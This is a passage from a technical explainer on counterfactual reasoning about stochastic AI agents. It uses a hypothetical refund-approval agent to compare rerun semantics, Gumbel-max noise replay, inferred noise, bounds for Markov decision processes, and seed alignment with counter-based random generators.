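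The disagreement is about how much the imagined run should have in common with the actual one. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, build a mathematical framework in which this is an explicit choice. Two worlds can share anything from no information, which makes them independent, to as much as possible. They point out that in structural causal models, the worlds share all the noise by definition. For an agent with tools, an intermediate amount is often the most plausible.

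### What an edit leaves alone

Suppose the refund agent always looks up the order before it decides, and the lookup times out in 20% of runs for reasons unrelated to the message. The following approval rates are consistent with the overall figures:

| | Lookup works (80% of runs) | Lookup times out (20% of runs) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Without the sentence | 35% | 10% | 30% |

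On Tuesday the lookup timed out and the agent approved the refund. If an investigator reruns the whole agent on the edited message, it repeats the lookup, which will probably work, and the overall chance of refusal is 70%. But by Beckers's definition the timeout should stay fixed, because the edit changes none of its causes. The investigator then redraws only the model's reply, and the chance of refusal is 90%. If the lookup had worked on Tuesday, that chance would be 65%. One approval in ten follows a timeout, so the average chance of refusal over all approvals is 67.5%.

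A complete rerun therefore gives the wrong answer for this agent, even if one accepts Beckers's theory. The investigator has to replay what the tool returned and let only the model sample again.

How much to replay depends on what caused the tool's result. The model writes the lookup request. If it sends the same order number in the imagined run, the lookup has the same causes and times out again. If it searches by the customer's name instead, the result depends on how we model the fault. The new request gets a new draw if each request has its own 20% chance of timing out, but it fails too if the server was down all afternoon. An investigator who sees one request per run could not use the timeout rate to tell these faults apart, even though they lead to different counterfactuals.

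The theorem may also not apply to parts of the agent. Suppose the main model passes only the order number to a second model, which checks the return deadline. If the main model passes the same order number after the sentence is edited, the second model's report doesn't change. The theorem also fails for many reinforcement-learning agents, as Beckers notes. Researchers usually model these agents' surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot slipped on its tenth step. If an edited run brings it to the same square at the tenth step and it takes the same action, it slips again. If it is on any other square, whether it slips is random.

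Sidney Morgenbesser devised a case with the same structure, which philosophers have long debated. In the version in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism* (Phillips, 2007), Chump tosses an indeterministic coin and bets on heads while it is in the air. It lands tails. Chump seems right to say, "If I had bet tails, I would have won", because the bet had no influence on the coin.

Ahmed's *Out of the Closet* explains that such cases appear to refute the suppositional theory of counterfactuals, which is attractively simple. Roughly, the theory uses the probability of a win, just before the bet, on the supposition that Chump bet tails. This probability is 50%, and rerunning the whole scene gives the same result. Beckers's definition gives 100%, because the bet is not among the causes of the coin's fall, and this matches the common intuition.

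The timeout is like Morgenbesser's coin, since the edit does not affect it. On the literal reading, the pseudo-random number used to sample a token is also like the coin, because the prompt does not affect it. On the idealised reading, there is no random draw separate from the token, and the token depends on the prompt.

*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) identifies a problem with keeping actual outcomes. If a coin toss happened to turn out well, Beckers's definition makes it true that tossing the coin leads to a good result. The paper warns that a policymaker who relied on such statements might settle future relations between Switzerland and Luxembourg by tossing coins. Beckers (2024) had criticised an earlier version of the rival theory for confusing a claim about the toss that happened with a prediction about the next one. The refund agent shows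 why both kinds of statement are needed. Under Beckers's definition, it is certain that the agent would have approved Tuesday's message, because it did approve it, but if the customer sends the same message again, the chance of approval is 80%.

### Could an experiment decide?

In *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) doubts that such questions are worth asking. He points out that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different treatment or check assumptions about it, even though people's conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He argues that people don't need counterfactuals to work out the likely effects of an action. This is true for the customer who is deciding what to write next.

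Several replies were published with the article, including the one with Pearl's aspirin example. In another, the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland also defended counterfactuals, but allowed them to be random. As Beckers recounts, their random version assumes that the outcomes under different treatments are independent given all the relevant causes. Dawid had briefly suggested the same assumption in his article. For the refund agent, this assumption gives 70%, the same answer as the rerun rule.

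Beckers takes this agreement between opponents as a sign that independence is plausible, though not as proof. The agreement isn't the empirical evidence Dawid asked for, because independence is as untestable as any other coupling. Beckers calls independence a formal tool for making outcomes that never happened irrelevant.

Another of Beckers's examples, from Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), shows how much the answer depends on how the two possible outcomes are related. A player of Russian roulette spins and fires either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each with one bullet. Suppose the player picks the six-chamber gun and dies. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the seven-chamber gun would have spared the player is 6/7, or about 86%. If the seven-chamber gun would kill only when the six-chamber gun would too, the chance is 1/7, or about 14%. Gelman and Mikhaeil assume independence,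 which is natural for two separate guns, but further games could not test this assumption because each player fires only one gun.

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives a complete account of which counterfactual probabilities one can infer from experiments. The probabilities in the inner cells of the refund agent's two-by-two table are among those one cannot infer without an assumption such as monotonicity.

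Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) ask which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can physically draw samples from, and call these distributions realizable. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, apply the idea to systems in which different mechanisms can receive different versions of an input during the same run. Suppose the shop passes each message to a fraud checker as well as to the model that writes the reply. A developer could send the original message to the checker and the edited one to the model. No customer could produce this mixed case by submitting a message, but the developer can run it as often as needed and measure the sentence's effect through each component.

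Measuring the flip probability requires the same component to receive both messages under the same draws. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) uses Raghavan and Bareinboim's test to sort six quantities that might help narrow down a causal effect. Five are realizable, and the sixth is the probability that an outcome occurs without the treatment but not with it. For the refund agent, this is t, the share of draws in which removing the sentence would cause a refund. No trial can measure it, so the paper classes it as an assumption.

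That conclusion is right for patients and for customers who can only send messages. It does not hold for a developer who can record and restore every random draw, because software, unlike a patient, can go through the same situation twice.

For everyone else, *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) recommends separating what experiments can usually test from the counterfactual assumption, which it describes as arbitrary and unfalsifiable. Its method lets analysts change the assumption without re-estimating anything. An auditor of the refund agent could report the two measured approval rates as findings, and then give the flip probability separately under each coupling.

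### Causes of single events without fixed noise

There is also a way to talk about Tuesday's run without asking what the same draws would have done. The philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn extended to random systems a theory of actual causation, which is the study of what caused a particular event. As Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, summarise it, C is a probabilistic actual cause of E if

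- C and E both occurred, and
- E would have been less probable without C, with the relevant background circumstances as they actually were.

Their simplest example is a car that has to climb out of a valley. From the start, it moves to one of two states with equal probability. In one, it is further back and moving slowly, with the controller still accelerating, and it fails 69% of the time. In the other, it is further ahead and moving faster, and it fails 30% of the time. If the car passed through the slower state and failed, that state was a cause of the failure.

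Rafieioskouei and colleagues compare 0.345 with 0.15, which are these failure rates multiplied by the 50% chance of reaching each state. Multiplying makes no difference to the comparison when the chances are equal, but it could mislead when they differ. If the car reached the slower state only 10% of the time, the figures would be 0.069 and 0.27, and that state would no longer count as a cause even though it was just as dangerous. It is therefore better to compare the failure rates themselves.

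This definition is attractive for black-box agents because both probabilities come from ordinary runs. The sentence was in Tuesday's message, the agent approved the refund, and approval is less likely without the sentence, so the sentence was a cause. The definition can also take into account what happened in a particular run. With Tuesday's timeout held fixed, the approval rate is 40% with the sentence and 10% without it, so the sentence still counts as a cause. If the rate during timeouts were 40% either way, the sentence would not count as a cause of Tuesday's approval, although it would still be a cause on days when the lookup worked.

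Accounts of this kind usually rely on intuitions about examples. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, instead bases a rival definition on the role that claims about actual causes play in communicating and learning a causal model.

Fenton-Glynn's definition applies to a single run, but its result is weaker than a fixed-seed explanation. Two approvals that happened in the same recorded circumstances must get the same result. If the lookups weren't recorded, the sentence counts as a cause of every approval the agent gave when it was present, including those the agent would have given without it on the same random draws.

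## How can a model's random draws be held fixed or inferred afterwards?

To tell which approvals depended on the sentence, someone has to run the agent twice with the same random draws, once with each message. A developer can record the draws during a run and replay them. Someone who has the model but no recording can infer which draws might have produced the text it wrote. Both approaches need an exact rule for turning random numbers into tokens, such as Gumbel-max sampling.

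### Gumbel-max sampling

Hydari and Iqbal's toy support agent chose its next step according to where a single random number fell on a line. Gumbel-max sampling gives every option a random number of its own. At each step, the software

1. takes the logarithm of each token's probability,
2. draws a separate noise value for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that now and then produces a large value, and
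3. adds the two numbers and picks the token with the largest total.

Suppose the toy agent drew the noise values below. Both totals use the same noise, but editing the customer's message changed the probabilities.

| Next step | Noise | Original probability | Original total | Edited probability | Edited total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.30 | 0.637 | −0.15 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Escalate the case | 1.90 | 0.202 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
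| Ask a question | −0.40 | 0.142 | −2.35 | 0.04 | −3.62 |
| Deny the request | 0.80 | 0.019 | −3.16 | 0.01 | −3.81 |

The agent escalated the case, and with the edited message it would have looked up the order.

The method chooses each option with its assigned probability, p. Each Gumbel value can be written as −log E, where E follows the exponential distribution, the usual model of the wait for a random event. The option with the largest total is therefore the one with the smallest E/p. If E/p is treated as an option's wait, an option with twice the probability has half the average wait. The probability that an option has the shortest wait is p.

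Reusing the noise also guarantees counterfactual stability. An edit that changes an option's probability from p to p′ adds log(p′/p) to its total. An option that lost can overtake the winner only if its own addition is larger. So the outcome can switch from the observed token t to another token t′ only if

p′(t′)/p(t′) > p′(t)/p(t).

In the table, the edit roughly halves the probability of escalating and cuts the probability of asking a question by more than two thirds, so no noise values could make the agent switch from escalating to asking a question.

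If the refund agent made its decision with a single token, stability would fix the flip probability at 62.5%.

Stability applies to each token, not to the decision a whole run leads to. Suppose the agent makes one draw to pick a plan and another to decide. With the sentence, it checks the return deadline in 20% of runs and approves 20% of the time. In the other 80%, it looks up the account and approves 95% of the time. Without the sentence, it always looks up the account and approves 30% of the time. The overall approval rates are 80% and 30%, as before. But in the runs where the agent checked the deadline, removing the sentence raises the chance of approval from 20% to 30%. One in ten of those runs, or 2% of all runs, changes from a refusal to an approval, even though both draws are stable. The flip probability is then 65%.

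### Replaying stored noise

Every token in the vocabulary needs its own noise value at every step, which is a lot to store. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, store the state of the pseudo-random generator at each step instead, which takes only a few integers. After an edit, their algorithm

- keeps the original text up to the edit,
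- inserts the new words, and
- for each later step, restores the generator's state, recreates that step's noise, gets the model's new probabilities and picks the token with the largest total.

Each step has its own stored state, so the text after the edit starts with the noise that originally followed the edited passage, even if the edit changed the passage's length.

In one test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and ends up with nothing. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With fresh random draws, the wording diverged after a few words. With the original draws, the next sentence was identical, but later the captain's lost love returned and the story ended happily. When they instead deleted the word "trusty" from the description of her ship, only the last few words of the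 story changed.

Because the noise is held fixed, only the new name can explain the happy ending. But one story doesn't show that the model generally writes happier endings for characters named Maeve than for those named Lyra.

Chatzi and colleagues also measured how much of the original text replay preserves. Llama 3 and Ministral-8B-Instruct answered 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. In each answer, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen token with a plausible alternative, once in the first half and once in the second, and regenerated what followed. The new text was closer to the original with replayed noise than with fresh noise, for both models and at every temperature they tried. Replay also helped with the interval method (inverse-transform sampling) and a fixed order of tokens, but it preserved less of the text than it did with Gumbel-max sampling.

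Chatzi and colleagues tested for bias by asking the models to invent census records that listed each person's sex before their occupation, income and education. They then changed the sex in each record and regenerated what followed with the same noise. With Llama 3, this left most men's incomes the same or lower and most women's the same or higher. Men and women had exactly the same median income in the original records, so comparing the medians would not have revealed this. With Ministral, changing an Asian American person's race to Black moved their occupation away from science and engineering and towards the humanities.

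The test is small, with 114 usable records from Llama 3 and 158 from Ministral. Finding this kind of bias also doesn't require replay, because editing the records and drawing fresh noise many times would give the same average change in income. But the claim that *most* men would have earned the same or less depends on the sampler, much as the greeting's effect depended on the coupling. Replay shows what would have happened to each invented person under the sampler that produced the record, and it needs fewer runs.

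The method requires control of the software that runs the model, which customers of a hosted model do not have. Someone also has to store the random number generator's states before knowing which run will need explaining.

### Inferring noise from the text

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, start from text whose noise nobody recorded. The text rules out most noise values, because at each position the observed token must have had the largest total. For each position, their algorithm

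1. draws a value for the winning total,
2. draws a total for every other token, allowing only values below the winning one, and
3. subtracts each token's log-probability from its total, which leaves the noise.

For positions beyond the end of the observed text, the procedure draws fresh noise. This produces one set of noise values that could have led to the text, though probably not the set that actually did. Repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts. If the prompt and model stay the same, every set reproduces the original text exactly, which a rerun with new random draws would not.

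Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of changing a model while keeping the prompt the same. They had models continue 500 sentences from Wikipedia, inferred the noise, and replayed it through altered versions of the models. One alteration used MEMIT, a technique for rewriting facts a model has learned, to teach GPT2-XL that the Louvre is in Rome. Almost none of the Wikipedia sentences concerned the Louvre, so a precise alteration should have left almost all the continuations unchanged. But they still changed by 10–15% of their length, the least of any technique tested. Training Llama 3 to follow instructions had larger effects, and in one continuation an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player.

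They also took 75 sentences in which the original model placed the Louvre in Paris. After the alteration, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope.

Given the inferred noise, these differences are real effects of the alterations, but their size depends partly on the sampler. Chatzi and colleagues found that inverse-transform sampling preserves less text than Gumbel-max sampling, so the 10–15% figure reflects both the altered model and the assumed sampler.

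Inferring the noise requires the model's probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but a customer who receives only text cannot. The inference also assumes that Gumbel-max sampling produced the text. If the provider's software used another method, it never drew the inferred noise, and the counterfactual describes a different program with the same output probabilities.

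### When the software drops unlikely tokens

Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of them, and top-p sampling adds tokens from most to least likely until their combined probability passes a threshold. Chatzi and colleagues warn that with either method, Gumbel-max sampling may no longer satisfy counterfactual stability.

Stability can fail when an edit pushes the observed token below the cutoff. Suppose the software keeps only the two most likely tokens. On the original prompt, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, so the software drops C and then samples A. On the edited prompt, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36, so it drops A. If B's noise is high enough, the output switches from A to B. This violates stability, because B's probability fell and A's did not.

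Ravfogel and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the cut as part of the model's own computation. After the edit, A's probability counts as 0, not 0.30, so a switch to B is allowed. Stability therefore holds for the probabilities after the cut but can fail for those before it. In Chatzi and colleagues' experiments, the violations did little harm, since replayed text was still closer to the original than fresh text was under top-k and top-p sampling.

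The cut matters more when someone has to infer the noise. The cut excluded C on the original prompt, so the choice of A provides no information about C's noise. An investigator who doesn't know about the cut would conclude that C's noise was low enough for A to score higher, and would then underestimate the chance of C on the edited prompt.

### One set of probabilities, many answers

The choice of sampler can change the answer completely. Consider an example from Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. A system has three possible outcomes with these probabilities:

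| | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual input | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Alternative input | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

Outcome 1 occurred, but it could not have occurred with the alternative input. Beckers gives the probability that outcome 0 would have occurred with that input as 0.35 with Gumbel-max sampling and 0.40 on a rerun.

The figure of 0.35 follows from the race. Outcome 1 arrived first, at some time m, when neither of the others had arrived. An exponential wait has no memory, so having waited this long does not affect how much longer an option still has to wait. The exponential values of outcomes 0 and 2 are therefore 0.3m + A and 0.3m + B, where A and B are fresh exponential draws. With the alternative input, outcome 0 wins if

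(0.3m + A)/0.4 < (0.3m + B)/0.6, which simplifies to B > 0.15m + 1.5A.

The probability of this is 1/1.15 × 1/2.5, or about 0.348. The second factor, 0.40, is the probability on a rerun. The first factor is the entire effect of the observation. The time both outcomes have already waited counts more against outcome 0, because outcome 0 is the slower of the two with the alternative input.

Inverse-transform sampling gives a different answer. In the order 0, 1, 2, draws between 0.3 and 0.7 produce outcome 1 with the actual input. With the alternative input, draws below 0.4 produce outcome 0 and all others produce outcome 2. Only the draws between 0.3 and 0.4 lead from outcome 1 to outcome 0, which is a quarter of the draws that produce outcome 1. Listing the outcomes in another order changes the result again:

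| Method | Chance of outcome 0, given that outcome 1 occurred |
|---|---|
| Inverse-transform sampling, order 1, 2, 0 | 0 |
| Inverse-transform sampling, order 0, 1, 2 | 0.25 |
| Gumbel-max sampling | 0.35 |
| Rerun | 0.40 |
| Inverse-transform sampling, order 1, 0, 2 | 1 |

The order of the outcomes has no meaning, yet it is enough to move the answer from impossible to certain.

Stability rules out only some of these answers. With the alternative input, outcome 2's probability doubles while outcome 0's rises by a third, so a draw that gave outcome 2 cannot switch to outcome 0. Outcome 0 needs a probability of 0.4 with the alternative input, and the draws that originally gave outcome 0 can supply at most 0.3, so at least 0.1 must come from the draws that gave outcome 1. Those draws make up 0.4 of the total, so the share of them that switch to outcome 0 is at least 0.25. It can be as high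 as 1, because draws that gave outcome 0 can switch to outcome 2. Lally and colleagues report that the range remains 0 to 1 even with stability, but they apply the condition only to the outcome that occurred. The range of 0.25 to 1 comes from applying it to every outcome the system might have produced.

Stability determines the answer for two outcomes but leaves most of the range open for three, so the figure of 0.35 needs another justification. Ravfogel and colleagues appeal to a theory of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Each option has a fixed score, independent noise from one common distribution is added to each score, and the option with the highest total is chosen. If there are more than two options and the scores are log-probabilities, only Gumbel noise gives the right choice frequencies. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their use of Thurstone's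 theory as an appeal to precedent. That is a reasonable way to pick a default, but a provider's software need not work like Thurstone's model of a person.

Beckers objects that Gumbel-max sampling favours outcome 2 for no good reason. Outcomes 0 and 2 were equally likely with the actual input and neither occurred, so the observation is no reason to favour either. This is a fair objection to using 0.35 as a general answer, but it doesn't apply to a developer whose software uses Gumbel-max sampling, because that developer is reporting how the program behaves. If the developer had stored the noise, they wouldn't need a probability, since replaying it would give either outcome 0 or outcome 2.

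Gumbel-max sampling doesn't always change the fewest outcomes, either. In this example, it gives the same outcome for both inputs in 56% of draws. Inverse-transform sampling in the order 0, 1, 2 does so in 60%, the most any sampler could achieve. But with a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, a change in one token's probability shifts the intervals of all the tokens after it, which may be why inverse-transform sampling preserved less text in Chatzi and colleagues' experiments.

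### Bounds over every compatible model

Lally and colleagues compute the range of answers across all samplers instead of choosing one. They work with Markov decision processes and ask what would have happened if a reinforcement-learning agent had taken a different action.

They start from a general method that represents each possible noise value as a lookup table giving the next state for every combination of state and action. A causal model then assigns a probability to each table. One could search for the probabilities that make a counterfactual as likely or as unlikely as possible, but the number of tables quickly becomes unmanageable. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 16⁶⁴ tables, or about 10⁷⁷.

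Lally and colleagues prove that counterfactual probabilities can be bounded without a search. Let p be the probability of the transition that occurred, and q the ordinary probability of some next state under the alternative action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that state lies between max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) and min(1, q/p). With only two outcomes, these are Tian and Pearl's bounds on the flip probability.

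To narrow such ranges, they add stability and their own condition, counterfactual monotonicity. Under this condition, an outcome that occurred must be at least as likely in the counterfactual as it ordinarily would be, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't must be no more likely than it ordinarily would be. This differs from the monotonicity that epidemiologists assume. In the three-outcome example, outcome 0 can then have a probability of at most 0.4 and outcome 2 at most 0.6. These must add up to 1, so outcome 0 has a probability of exactly 0.40, as on a rerun. For the refund agent, once an approval is observed, the chance that it would have refused without the sentence cannot exceed 70%, so the flip probability lies between 62.5% and 70%.

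The condition is plausible but untestable, and in practice it often makes little difference to the bounds. In a grid world where moves often go wrong, the average width of the bounds was 0.55 with both assumptions and 0.65 with neither. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the widths were 0.138 and 0.140. So the width depends mainly on how random the environment is, and the bounds may be too wide to be useful when it is very random.

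Lally and colleagues use the bounds to find the alternative course of action with the best worst-case result. In the more random grid world, their method's worst-case score averaged −81, compared with −230 for a method that assumed Gumbel-max sampling. Some advantage was inevitable because their method optimises this score, but the gap shows how much someone could lose by trusting the wrong causal model. When they compared average results instead, the Gumbel-max method sometimes did better, for example on a sepsis case that had ended badly.

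This approach requires the exact probability of every transition, which people rarely know outside a simulator, but it doesn't require the noise, the seed or even the policy's internals. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) extends the approach by estimating the probabilities from recorded runs. It puts a confidence interval around each probability and finds the widest counterfactual range that any combination of values inside the intervals allows. If the intervals contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the counterfactual ranges are also right with at least 90% confidence.

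By the same reasoning, having only a limited number of test runs widens the refund agent's bounds. Suppose an investigator knows only that the approval rate with the sentence is between 75% and 85%, and that the refusal rate without it is between 65% and 75%. The flip probability could then be from 0.53 to 1, compared with 0.625 to 0.875 if the investigator knew the rates exactly.

In one grid world, the true average score of an improved policy was 333. With exact probabilities, the method put it between 249 and 387 on average. Estimates from 10,000 recorded runs widened the range to 183–398, and estimates from a million runs gave 241–389. Most of the width that remained with a million runs therefore came from not knowing the causal model.

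Lally and colleagues also look for the smallest number of action changes that guarantees a better average result under every compatible model. In one run that ended in a fire, changing a single action avoided the fire in most counterfactual runs, but none of them reached the goal. When two actions were changed, more than 60% reached it. The Gumbel-max method often underestimated this number because it looked for changes that worked under only one causal model.

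The extension requires recorded states and actions from many runs, and knowledge of which transitions are possible. That is realistic for a robot in a small simulated world. But a language-model agent's state includes everything it has read and written, so almost no state occurs twice. A customer can still use the one-step formulas for such an agent by treating the whole run as a single step from message to decision.

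### Counterfactuals about what an action means

Replaying an agent's token noise can also preserve the number of the option it chose rather than the kind of action it took. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a text adventure in which the agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They ask what it would have done if it had met a lion instead. In the lion scene, option 2 is to face the animal, and options 1 and 3 are the cautious ones.

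Some invented probabilities show how serious the problem can be. Suppose the agent picks options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in the bear scene, and 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 in the lion scene. Only option 2 is more likely in the lion scene. Under stability, an agent that picked option 2 in the bear scene must therefore pick it again in the lion scene, so Gumbel-max replay implies with certainty that an agent that hid from the bear would have faced the lion.

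Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the action. They label each action, here as cautious or bold, infer a counterfactual label from the observed one, and then choose among the actions with that label in the new situation. The cautious actions have a total probability of 60% in the bear scene (hiding and running away) and 50% in the lion scene (options 1 and 3). If we apply stability to the labels, a bold agent never becomes cautious, so an agent that was cautious with the bear stays cautious with probability 0.50/0.60, or about 83%. This is split between options 1 and 3 in proportion to their ordinary probabilities, giving 50% and 33%. The chance that the agent faces the lion falls from 100% to 17%.

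This seems much closer to what people want to know when they ask what an agent would have done. But it still requires choosing a coupling, now for the labels. If each action has one definite label and all the randomness lies in the choice of action, Pona and colleagues' equations carry no information over from the observed run and give the same answer as a rerun, a 50% chance of caution. To get 83%, one has to assume that the choice between caution and boldness has its own noise, which stays the same when the bear becomes a lion. Stability then determines the answer if there are only two labels, but with three or more the answer again depends on the assumed sampler.

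Pona and colleagues tested their method on a game about ethical choices, on short biographies and on Reddit comments. It kept the meaning of the original and counterfactual actions more consistent than token-level methods did. They designed it to do this, so the result shows that it works as intended but not that it recovers what the agent would really have done. They also prove that the counterfactual probabilities, averaged over the noise, equal the agent's ordinary probabilities in the new situation, so on average the method agrees with fresh runs of the agent.

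This method needs the least access to the model of all these methods. It requires only samples of the agent's output in both situations, labelled by human annotators, a trained classifier or a second language model. A shop's customer could in principle use it on the refund agent, with "approve", "refuse" and "escalate" as the labels. The answer depends partly on the choice of labels. Labels that are too broad hide differences that matter, and labels that are too narrow bring back the problems of token-level replay.

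### Calibrating inferred noise in a simulator

Some of the noise comes from the environment, and a run can reveal a good deal about it. Suppose a customer asked for a refund, and the shop wants to know how long an exchange would have taken instead. The time the refund took helps indicate how busy the staff were that day, so the shop can infer a plausible delay and use it to predict the time for the exchange.

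Such a prediction may be badly wrong, but a developer with a good simulator can measure the error by running the same day twice with the same delays, once with each request. Conformal prediction, a standard statistical technique, turns these measurements into a guarantee. The developer simulates, say, 99 cases both ways and records how far each prediction missed the simulated answer. The 90th smallest miss becomes the margin of error for new predictions. If a new case comes from the same source as the 99, the true answer falls within the margin at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the method for inferring the delays is poor, although the margin will then be wide.

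The guarantee holds on average across cases, so it can fail more often for unusual ones, such as requests made during a strike. It also assumes that the simulator pairs the two versions correctly. If the simulator assumes that a busy day delays both refunds and exchanges, but in reality different teams handle them, the margin will be wrong, and no comparison within the simulator could reveal the error. The developer must be able to set the environment's noise during calibration, but needs only a record of what happened in the run being explained.

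## Why is reusing the seed often not enough?

A developer who wants to know whether Tuesday's approval depended on the sentence might rerun the agent on the edited message with the same seed. The generator will produce the same numbers in the same order, but the seed doesn't determine which event gets which number. If the edit makes the agent take one step more or fewer, all later events can get different numbers.

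### How one missing draw shifts the rest

Suppose one generator supplies the numbers for every chance event in the refund agent's run, and Tuesday's seed yields 0.62, 0.25 and 0.71. The order lookup times out if its number is below 0.20. If the lookup works, the agent approves the refund when the decision's number is below 0.90 with the sentence, or below 0.35 without it. The sentence also prompts the agent to check how long the customer has had an account. This check uses up a number, but its result doesn't affect the decision.

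| Event | Original message | Edited message, same seed | Edited message, same number for each event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 0.62, works | 0.62, works | 0.62, works |
| Account check | 0.25, works | Does not happen | Does not happen |
| Decision | 0.71, approves | 0.25, approves | 0.71, refuses |

With the same seed, the agent approves both messages, so the sentence seems irrelevant. If the decision instead keeps its own random number, the agent refuses the edited message, which means Tuesday's approval did depend on the sentence.

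Over many seeds, the random number used for the decision in the edited run is independent of the one used in the original run. A developer who replayed thousands of approvals this way, all from runs in which the lookup worked, would find that 65% turned into refusals, just as with fresh draws. With correctly matched numbers, (0.90 − 0.35)/0.90, or about 61%, would turn into refusals. The error can be larger when the edit has no effect on the decision. Suppose that writing "Hi" instead of "Hello" made the agent skip the account check but left its approval rate at 90% when the lookup works. A tenth of those approvals would then seem to depend on the greeting, although none would with matched numbers.

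Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same problem in simulations of epidemics. Their toy program goes through a list of people and draws a random number to decide whether each one catches a disease. It draws a second number, for the incubation time, only if the person catches it. Person 2's infection therefore depends on the third number in the sequence if person 1 falls ill, but on the second if a vaccine protects person 1. Vaccinating person 1 can thus change whether person 2 falls ill, even though nothing in the model connects them. To describe what the program computes, one has to add a variable for the position of the number that decides person 2's infection, K₂ = 2 + I₁, where I₁ is 1 if person 1 is infected and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement-learning agent in a simulator has this problem whenever its actions affect how many random events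 the simulator generates.

Interventional explanations remain valid despite the shift. Each run still uses properly random numbers, so the approval rates over many seeds are correct for both messages. But the developer may lose precision. Simulation experts often reuse random numbers because the results of matched runs tend to rise and fall together, which makes the difference between them easier to measure. For the refund agent, the variance of the difference within one pair of runs is 0.25 + 2t, where t is again the share of draws in which removing the sentence causes a refund. The variance is 0.37 for independent runs and 0.25 if removal never causes a refund, so with good matching the developer would need about a third fewer runs. But at t = 0.2 the variance is 0.65, and the developer would need 76% more runs than with independent draws. Buffalo and colleagues warn that misaligned draws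 can have this effect.

### Tying each draw to an event

The remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and the name of the event that uses it. Ordinary generators keep a running position, which moves forward with every draw. Counter-based generators instead compute each random-looking number from a pair of inputs, and the same pair always gives the same number. The refund agent's software could combine the seed with the name "decision" to get the decision's number, and with "account check" to get the account check's number. If the account check doesn't happen, the software never computes its number, and the decision's number stays the same.

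Buffalo and colleagues call the property that this restores execution invariance. A program has it, for a given set of interventions, if any random event that occurs in two scenarios gets the same noise in both when the program starts from the same seed. In symbols,

U_e = g(s, id_e),

where s is the seed, g is a fixed function, and id_e is a name for event e that does not depend on what happened earlier in the run.

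An older remedy gives each class of events its own random number generator, for example one for tool failures and another for tokens. A longer reply then cannot shift the numbers used for tool failures, but an extra tool call still shifts the numbers for all later tool calls. Some sampling methods also use a variable number of draws per event, so the numbers can fall out of alignment even when both runs contain the same events.

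To test for violations, the developer can add a placebo, a step that makes extra draws and does nothing else, and rerun the program from the same seed. If the outcome changes, the program is not execution-invariant, but an unchanged outcome does not prove that it is. Buffalo and colleagues support their argument with the toy model and do not report how often real simulations fail such a test. The remedy should require little computation. They cite 2011 timings in which one counter-based generator was about 5% faster than a popular ordinary generator and another took about twice as long as the ordinary one.

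Deciding which events count as the same in both scenarios is harder. Buffalo and colleagues imagine a patient who has an appointment with one health worker in the first scenario and a different worker in the second. If the key identifies the appointment, the patient gets the same random draw in both scenarios, but if it identifies the pair of people, the second scenario gets a new draw. Both choices are coherent, and software can't decide between them. For the refund agent, a key such as "first lookup" would preserve a timeout even if the edited run searched by name instead of order number, whereas a key that included the search term would give the new request a separate draw for whether it fails.

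Keys can also be too coarse or too detailed. If every lookup shares the key "lookup", either all of them time out or none do. If the key includes the whole conversation so far, every event after the edit gets new noise, and the replay is just a rerun. The choice of keys therefore determines where a replay falls between rerun semantics and fixed-seed semantics.

In free text, it is often unclear which event in the edited run corresponds to a given event in the original. Chatzi and colleagues store generator states that tie each random draw to a position in the text, so if the edited run has one extra word before the verdict, the verdict gets the noise from the next position. A developer can avoid this by having the agent give its verdict in a separate call with its own key. The reasoning before the verdict remains hard to match, and *Causal Agent Replay* leaves sharing random numbers across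 diverging conversations as a future refinement.

### Identical snapshots that diverged

Replaying a long run from the beginning takes time, so a developer may prefer to save a snapshot partway through and continue from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether a restored snapshot continues as the original run would have. They used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment for agents with tools. They replaced the language model with a fixed script that contained the right answers, so random tool failures were the only source of chance. The script retried any failed call up to ten times.

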